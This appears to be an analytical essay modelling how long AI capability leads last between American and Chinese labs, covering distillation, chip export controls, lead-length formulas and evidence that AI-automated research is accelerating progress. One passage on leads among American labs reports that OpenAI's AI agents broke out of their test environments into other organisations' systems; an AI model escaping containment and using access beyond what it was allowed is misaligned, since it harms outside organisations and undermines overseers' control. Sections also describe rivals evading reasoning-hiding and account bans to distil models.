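Leaders can hide their models' reasoning from rivals who would train on it. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, got 1 percent of school arithmetic problems right before training and 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. When it also trained on the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it got 52 to 55 percent right. On the harder problems in MATH, the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

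OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning by default, and Google later began hiding Gemini's. Rivals have found ways around this. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces training data even when the original reasoning is hidden.

A leader can also delay a release or restrict it to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Labs without access can't distil the model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent labs, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. But a leader that holds back its best model gives up revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access to its models soon.

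Blocking particular users is cheaper but easy to evade. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs buy access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it. The company now looks for patterns typical of distillation, checks some types of customer more strictly and shares what it finds with other labs. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation this way and that restricting chips would do far more. Anthropic also supports chip restrictions, partly because labs need advanced chips to distil at scale.

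The theft of a finished model's parameters would be a more serious loss, because a rival that stole them would get all of the model's capabilities without paying for any of the training and could modify it freely. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to encourage or require strong information security at the leading labs. Security can also slow the spread of algorithms, but labs can't easily stop researchers from taking what they know to a new employer.

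## How long does a lead last?

A lead's length depends on how far apart two labs are and how fast the follower moves. In the earlier example, a ninefold advantage in research effort and training compute gave a two-year lead when both labs tripled their resources every year and neither learned from the other. The same reasoning works for any advantage and growth rate. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

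### Two labs that learn nothing from each other

Suppose the leader has k times the follower's research effort and k times its training compute, and that all these quantities grow at the same rate, g. The labs are equally good at research, and both have been growing steadily for years. In that case, each lab's algorithmic efficiency grows at r times g. Putting that growth rate into the idea production function and solving for A gives:

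A = constant · R^r

The constant depends on θ, λ, β and g, which are the same for both labs, so a lab's algorithms depend only on its own research effort. The follower will have the leader's present algorithms once its effort has grown k-fold. By then its training compute has also grown k-fold, so it can train the leader's present model. The time this takes is:

lead = ln(k) / g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 1.10 for a lab that triples its inputs every year. A tenfold advantage gives a lead of 2.30 / 1.10, or 2.1 years, and a 3.5-fold advantage gives 1.1 years. The table's last column shows the gap in ECI points, assuming r = 1 and the slopes measured earlier, which range from 4.0 to 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e.

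| Leader's advantage (k) | Lead if inputs grow 1.5-fold a year | Lead if inputs double | Lead if inputs triple | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 6 to 9 |
| 3.5 | 3.1 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 10 to 16 |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 18 to 30 |

When growth is slower, the same gap in capability takes more months to close. The OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used show compute growth slowing from about 2028. If that happens, Chinese labs could fall further behind in months even if American models were no further ahead in capability.

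If the leader keeps outspending the follower by the same ratio, its lead stays the same length. To extend the lead, it has to increase the ratio. If the leader tripled its inputs every year while the follower doubled them, the lead would grow by about seven months each year. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated competitions in which the leader pulls further ahead because widespread use of its AI brings in money for further investment. In other simulations, the competitors converge.

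A new advantage in research effort takes time to produce better algorithms. Suppose two labs are level, λ is 0.5, and one suddenly raises its effort above the other's and keeps it there. Half of its eventual lead in algorithms arrives in about 1.3 years if the increase is small, but in about 0.8 years if the increase is tenfold, because a much larger effort finds the easy improvements sooner.

This delay matters when interpreting an estimate by Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought. He suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two labs are equally capable. His figure fits λ = 0.5, since 3.5^0.5 is 1.87. If β is also 0.5, this speed advantage shrinks over time. After one year, the American lab's algorithms are about seven months ahead and improving 1.4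 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. After two years, they are ten months ahead and improving 1.2 times as fast. The lead eventually settles at just under 14 months.

Parrack wants American labs to slow their research for the sake of safety. He argues that they could give up some of their lead, then rebuild it by spending twice as much on research as China. By the formula, spending twice as much supports a lead of about 7.6 months, or less if ideas leak. That is roughly the lead American labs have now, so they could rebuild it this way but not extend it much.

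He also warns that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal a model or its algorithms overnight. But theft wouldn't remove the difference in compute. With 3.5 times the training compute and r = 1, the leader's next training run would put it about seven months ahead again, even if both labs used identical algorithms. The leader would regain the other half of its lead over the following years as its larger research effort produced better algorithms.

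### Why the real lead is shorter

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. If inputs triple every year, the formula implies that a 1.9-fold advantage in inputs is enough for a seven-month lead. Other estimates also imply an advantage much smaller than the tenfold difference in chips.

| Estimate | Lead in months | Advantage that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on its V4 model | 3 to 6 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
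| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 1.9 |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2.1 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | 6 to 9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Anthropic, possible by 2028 | 12 to 24 | 3 to 9 |

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes the first figure from DeepSeek's technical paper. The Freedom Frequency range comes from Dan Wang. The last row comes from Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026), which gives the current lead as "at least several months" and describes a longer one as achievable if the US government acts.

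Part of the difference arises because compute is only one input to research. China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). If a Chinese lab had equally good staff but a tenth of an American lab's compute, and compute had a weight of two-thirds in research, the American lab would have 4.6 times the research effort instead of ten times. With the same tenfold advantage in training compute as before, its lead would fall from 25 months to 21, which is still three times the lead Epoch AI measures.

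Spillovers shorten it further. In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country behind the technological frontier improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to adopt. Adding their catch-up term to the follower's idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β) + c · (A_leader / A − 1)

The expression in brackets is the leader's proportional advantage in algorithms, and c measures how quickly the follower absorbs it. If the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient as the follower's and c = 0.5, copying alone would improve the follower's algorithms by about 65 percent if that rate held for a year. The next table assumes λ = β = 0.5, a tenfold advantage in research effort and tripling inputs. Its last column also assumes that distillation cuts the tenfold difference in training compute to 3.3-fold, in line with Anson Ho's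 guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold.

| Speed of copying (c) | Leader's advantage in algorithms | Lead with ten times the training compute | Lead if distillation cuts that to 3.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no copying) | 10-fold | 25 months | 19 months |
| 0.1 | 4.6-fold | 21 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 17 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 1.7-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
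| Instant copying | none | 13 months | 7 months |

At c = 1, the follower gets about 60 percent of its algorithmic progress from the leader. But copying algorithms can't cut the total lead by more than half in this example, because it doesn't increase the follower's training compute. The lead falls to seven months only if the follower copies instantly and also benefits greatly from distillation.

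Faster algorithmic progress is another possible explanation. When labs share all their algorithms, the lead is ln(k) divided by the growth rate of effective compute, so faster shared progress shortens it. Epoch AI's best guess is that the efficiency of the whole training process grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold difference in training compute gives a lead of only eight months. We can't tell from the measured lag whether Chinese labs copy almost everything, gain a lot from distillation, or benefit from rapid shared progress.

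The catch-up term also leaves out the roughly three months a follower needs to train a new model with a copied idea. Including that time would lengthen every lead in the table.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasters expected China to close the gap with the United States, and others expected it to widen. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim, then at RAND, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He reasoned that a country with a tenth of the chips can still produce a flagship model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training one. He expected a chip shortage to hurt more in running AI across an economy, where ten times the chips means ten times as many AI workers.

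Chinese models didn't match American ones on the ECI. Four Chinese models released between July and early December 2025, two from Alibaba and one each from Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored between 144.6 and 145.3 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 154 in November. Heim's forecast did better on the Arena ratings behind Stanford's figure of a 2.7 percent gap, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity. The forecast referred to leaderboards in general, so whether it came true depends on which one is used.

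The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made the opposite forecast in July 2025, writing that the capability gap should widen if technical trends held and chip controls increasingly hindered China. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was just under five ECI points when GPT-5 came out that August, almost nine by December, and just over five by July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. CNAS was right for about five months, but the gap barely changed over the full year.

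An earlier report from CNAS predicted that anyone denied new chips would be "quickly priced out" of keeping pace with frontier research. Chinese labs have kept pace, but this was not a proper test of the forecast, because they continued to use advanced American chips through smuggling and rented data centres.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with American models on three simulated computer networks built for testing cyberattacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the Chinese model, released in October, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. That is a lag of about four months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. These results don't support the view of some analysts that the previous version, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap to within "weeks", as reported in *Why China's open-weight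 AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the best American models on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but that is only one skill. In December 2026, EconoTimes still put Kimi K3.1 Pro well behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

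The formula predicts a fairly steady gap if the ratio of inputs is steady, and Epoch AI offers the same explanation. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap between Chinese and American labs hasn't changed much because the overall difference in their compute hasn't either. He doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

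### What chip rules can change

In the formula, export controls work by raising k. Each doubling of k lengthens the lead by ln(2)/g, or 7.6 months if inputs triple every year and the labs learn nothing from each other. If algorithms spread freely and r is 1, each doubling adds only 3.8 months.

American export law long covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic's essay cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. In November the Commerce Department closed the loophole with its own rule. It also introduced licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion to China, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers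 to use foreign factories.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how such rules could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws export licences for the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. The lead times in the table come from applying the formula to Rhodium's ratios, assuming that inputs triple every year and r = 1.

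| Scenario | US compute relative to China's | Lead with no spillovers | Lead if algorithms spread freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access, 2027 | 7 times | 21 months | 11 months |
| Rented access, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 times | 18 months | 9 months |
| Rented access, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2027 without strict enforcement | 6 times | 20 months | 10 months |
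| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 times | 31 months | 15 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 times | 18 months | 9 months |

These leads are all long-run values, and most are longer than today's lead, so the differences between rows are more useful than the leads themselves. Strict enforcement in 2027 would add four to eight months to the lead, but the full effect would take a few years because Chinese labs would keep the algorithms they already have.

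Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls would only make China build its own chips sooner. In Rhodium's figures, the ratio in 2030 is 5 with strict rules and strong Chinese chip production, the same as with looser rules and weak production. So even if strict rules caused the whole difference between weak and strong production, the United States would end up with the same ratio as under looser rules, but with less revenue from China.

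Most evidence on Chinese chip production points to the weaker outcome for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Enforcement could matter as much as the export rules, though. Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. He estimates that together they are as powerful as about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

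Doubling k would lengthen a seven-month lead to between 11 and 15 months, so the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is plausible. The top is close to the 27 months that a 12-fold ratio would give if Chinese labs learned nothing from American ones. Reaching 24 months would therefore take strict chip controls, a near-complete stop to distillation and other spillovers, and a few years for the effects to build up. Anthropic gives no calculation for its range. It wants the government to act on both chips and distillation, and it competes with the labs that these policies would hold back.

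A chip shortage would also make Chinese labs release models less often. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Longer intervals raise the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release, because the old model falls further behind until its successor arrives. If the interval grows from six months to twelve, the average lag rises by three months, and the lag just before a release rises by six.

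### Leads among American labs

OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million chips, so k is close to 1 and the formula predicts almost no lasting lead. Events in November 2026 fit this prediction. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower, a gap of about four months of progress. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 was released, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

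OpenAI can't have made four months of progress in a week, so its new model was nearly finished when Anthropic's came out. The five-point gap therefore mostly reflected which company released first. In Epoch AI's data, Google also had a brief lead in 2025, taking the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March and losing it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. Google kept the record longer after releasing Gemini 3 Pro that November, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about two points lower in December.

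When labs' resources differ modestly, the leads are longer but still short. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic had about three-quarters as many chips as OpenAI in late 2025, which would give OpenAI a lead of about three months under the formula. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5's ECI score in November 2025, three and a half months after GPT-5 came out. One pair of models could agree with the formula by luck, but Chinese labs were further behind at the time. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking the same month, almost seven months after an American model had passed its score.

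The American lead over China is the lead of whichever American lab is ahead at the moment. Because several strong American labs release models at different times, the best American model so far stays ahead of the typical American lab's, and a Chinese lab trails the typical American lab by less than it trails the best one. A setback at one company therefore matters much more to that company than to the country. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Such a delay can erase an American lab's entire lead over its closest rival, while the other American labs keep most of the country's lead over China.

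## Does the answer change when AI does the research?

The leads calculated so far assume that a lab's research effort comes only from the people it hires and the chips it buys, but its models now help build the next ones. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that these systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent.

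When AI does the research, compute supplies researchers as well as experiments, because a lab can run many copies of a model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once a model matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Better models add research effort, which produces better algorithms and, in turn, still better models. Chip makers have long had a similar loop, since faster chips run better design software. But a new chip factory takes years to build, while a lab can use a new model for research almost immediately.

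### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues, who work together as the Elasticity Institute, calculated when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the lab stops adding staff and chips. It happens when

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

- The returns to research, r, convert extra effort into better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1.
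- The effect of capability on research effort is the proportional gain in effort from one more ECI point.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is the number of ECI points a lab gains when its algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient. They use 6.5.

With these values, one ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make all of Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

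They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive.

Even below the threshold, the loop amplifies the capability gains a lab buys in other ways. Suppose a larger training run adds ten ECI points. At 9 percent per point, research effort rises 2.4-fold, and with r = 1 the lab's algorithms eventually become 2.4 times as efficient, which adds 5.6 points. Those points lead to another 3.2, and each later round adds less, bringing the total to about 23 points, including the original ten. At the threshold, every round would add another ten points.

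The threshold depends heavily on r and the slope. If r is 2.1, as Epoch AI's best guess about algorithmic progress implies, each point needs to add only about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. If the slope is 4.0, the flatter value measured across Meta's Llama models, each point needs to add about 25 percent.

### How good is the 9 percent?

The estimate rests on a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR (2026) judged that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own speed-up. METR (2026) also says that surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments. In METR's own survey of technical workers, people reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Spread over the same 16 points, that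 gain is 2 to 4 percent per point.

The arithmetic also biases the estimate upward. The fourfold figure comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which scores about four points more than Opus 4.8, and spreading the gain over 20 points instead of 16 gives 7 percent per point. More importantly, engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort. If staff account for a third of it and experiments for the rest, making staff four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

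Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Newer self-reports don't clearly show this. Cotra reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12-fold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about 33 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 12-fold gain is still only 8 percent per point, compounded.

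A separate check uses research budgets. Older studies of how labs can trade training compute against running compute imply that one more ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems to get the effect on total research effort. If the share were 10 percent, one point would add 1.5 to 3 percent to total effort. The share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold.

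No lab publishes the share of its research compute that runs coding assistants, but that share is rising quickly. At OpenAI it grew 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1 percent at the start. A lab that expands its use of AI assistants this fast presumably finds them worth the chips they take from experiments.

### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

The formula treats research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough copies of a mediocre model can do anything a brilliant researcher can. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He models research as a set of tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work a chip produces on those tasks. In his model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if both improve fast enough.

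If chips produce more work but AI systems learn no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit total research effort. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well research tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise total research effort at most sixfold. If AI systems could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be more than 300-fold. If AI systems learn new tasks but each chip produces no more work, the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

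Tadepalli calculates one return for the work done per chip and another for the share of tasks AI can do, and both must exceed 1. Work per chip grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For the share of tasks, he starts from METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to better algorithms. He uses the time people need for METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. The resulting return is 3.45.

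Both central estimates are above 1, but both are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, AI systems learned new tasks fast enough but the work done per chip grew too slowly. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the ranges come from noisy data on past AI development.

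His model also leaves out experiment compute, which matters for the estimate closest to the threshold. Experiment compute grew faster than research staff, so counting both would raise the growth rate of research inputs. With the weights that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, the return on work per chip falls from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues consider the case in which AI does all the research. The share of tasks then no longer matters, and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Whether progress accelerates depends only on whether r exceeds 1. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. If r is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI's own inputs, progress would gradually slow.

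### Has progress sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked inside the company for eleven weeks, with access to internal scores, compute and staffing data. METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

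METR's estimate depends on how the scores are analysed, with different methods giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and on which models are included. Adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Epoch AI's public index gives a result similar to 1.4. Its best score rose about 20 points, from 153.5 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, compared with the earlier trend of 14, though Epoch AI changed its statistical method during that month.

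Two readings of the Anthropic data compete. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected a large one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by moderate acceleration, and found that this fits METR's data quite well. In that version, progress since Mythos is 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models alone allow for a single jump but the unreleased ones do not. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.)

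Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's main reasons. The study also covers tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up progress on easily checked tasks first, so a doubling on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean a doubling on others.

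*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, meaning their prediction error before any post-training, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen. From these data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The scaling law described earlier predicts a slowdown instead.

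AI doing the research may not be the cause of the steep drop. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the drop should flatten once OpenAI has applied the research it accumulated.

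Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and also notes that loss does not capture this stage.

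The ECI has not broken from its trend as sharply as OpenAI's loss has. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report from Techkoll, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. These statements can both be true because ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace. AI systems could be supplying much of that extra effort without visibly speeding up progress.

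### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI but calls the figure substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers and experiment compute count equally, so the researchers' output must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess to about tenfold. She notes that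 this is near the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff report, though that figure has the usual problems of a survey.

AI assistance has to keep growing to sustain faster progress, because the speedup from a one-off improvement in researchers' output fades, just as it does after a one-off increase in staff.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so the lab has a strong reason to buy more research compute. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI were the only change, researchers would need to produce 3.5 times as much to double the pace of software progress. If research compute had also grown to 1.5 times its expected level, they would need to produce only 2.5 times as much. Allowing for the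 extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the acceleration is an ordinary return on a bigger budget. The dispute is hard to settle without Anthropic's figures for research compute.

### A lead of the same length can be worth more

Having AI do the research need not change the length of a lead. Suppose a follower has the staff, chips and training compute today that the leader had two years ago, and neither lab learns from the other. The follower then repeats the leader's history two years late, even if that history includes a sudden AI-driven acceleration, so the lead is still two years.

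Having AI do the research changes how far ahead the leader is while the lead lasts. The table converts leads of four and seven months into ECI points. The rate of 29 points a year is dprkay's reading of the recent trend in Anthropic's internal index. The last row multiplies the trend of 14 points a year by ten, the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate for fully automated research.

| Pace of progress | ECI points per year | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
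|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Frontier trend since September 2024 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Anthropic since October 2025 | 29 | 10 | 17 |
| Ten times the trend since 2024 | 140 | 47 | 82 |

At Anthropic's recent pace, a seven-month lead is worth 17 ECI points, or more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. If progress were ten times the earlier rate, the same lead would be worth almost six years of progress at that earlier rate. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, which might give its rivals a reason to act first. Scores that far above today's are an extrapolation, but faster progress also widens a lead measured by task length. A seven-month lead means tasks twice as long if task length doubles every seven months, and about three times as long if it doubles every 131 days.

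If algorithms spread instantly, the labs differ only in training compute, and a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 9 to 15 ECI points at any pace of progress. At 14 points a year, the follower needs 8 to 13 months to gain that many points, and at 29 points a year it needs only 4 to 6. So when AI speeds up research, the lead gets shorter in months but the capability gap stays the same. If labs keep their algorithms secret, the capability gap widens and the lead in months doesn't change.

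### Reasons to expect wider leads

Automating research removes one of the follower's main advantages. Chinese labs have many good researchers, so their shortage of chips reduces only part of their research effort. In the earlier example, American labs had ten times the compute and equally good staff, which gave them 4.6 times the research effort. If AI systems did all the researchers' work, the amount of research labor would also depend on chips.

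The resulting advantage would be less than tenfold, because AI researchers depend on memory bandwidth, and American labs have only 6.2 times as much of it. The two ratios combined give American labs about 8.5 times the research effort. If neither side learned from the other, automating researchers would lengthen the American lead only modestly, from 21 months to about 24. Most of the effect of automation comes from the faster pace.

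A leader can also use its best model for research before anyone else has it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its outside partners. Models gained about 1.6 points in six weeks at the old pace and gain 3.3 at Anthropic's recent pace. If each point really adds 9 percent to research effort, a 3.3-point lead gives the leader about a third more effort than a rival that has the same staff and chips but relies on the leader's public models. If each point adds 3 percent, the leader has about a tenth more effort.

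Money forms another loop, because better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their condition, where it makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. Power supplies, chip production and data centre construction times slow the loop, so it affects leads over years, while software improvements can affect them within months.

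### Reasons to expect the same leads or shorter ones

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and testing takes compute. In the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with the same research compute speeds up software progress 3.5-fold. If researchers and experiments are close to perfect complements, which data from the labs can't rule out, the extra labour adds almost nothing. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although a lab can keep improving an existing model through post-training in the meantime.

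A shortage of experiments would limit the acceleration but wouldn't help the follower much, because the leader has more chips for experiments too. Leads would then stay close to the lengths calculated without AI researchers. The leader also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

The easy gains may also run out. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each taking half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one. Cutting that step's compute by 90 percent cuts the total by 45 percent. Cutting it to zero halves the total, and progress then stops until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

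A spurt of this kind would give the leader a temporary advantage. Once the leader's progress slowed, a follower with similar AI systems would get the same easy gains a few months later. If the remaining improvements needed large experiments, the advantage in compute would again determine who leads.

Copying could also get faster. A follower that hears how a rival's method works can have its own AI systems, which are only months behind the leader's, write the code and run the tests. Followers can also rent the leaders' public models for their research. No study has measured whether AI assistants help followers copy more than they help leaders invent. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, which shows that the company thinks information about its research could help competitors.

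There is no sign so far that leads lengthened in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, yet OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's record-setting model within eight days. That would be expected if most frontier labs accelerated at about the same time. In October, Chinese labs were about four months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, roughly the same lag as before. But if the frontier is now advancing as fast as Anthropic's internal index, that lag is a gap of about ten ECI points instead of five.
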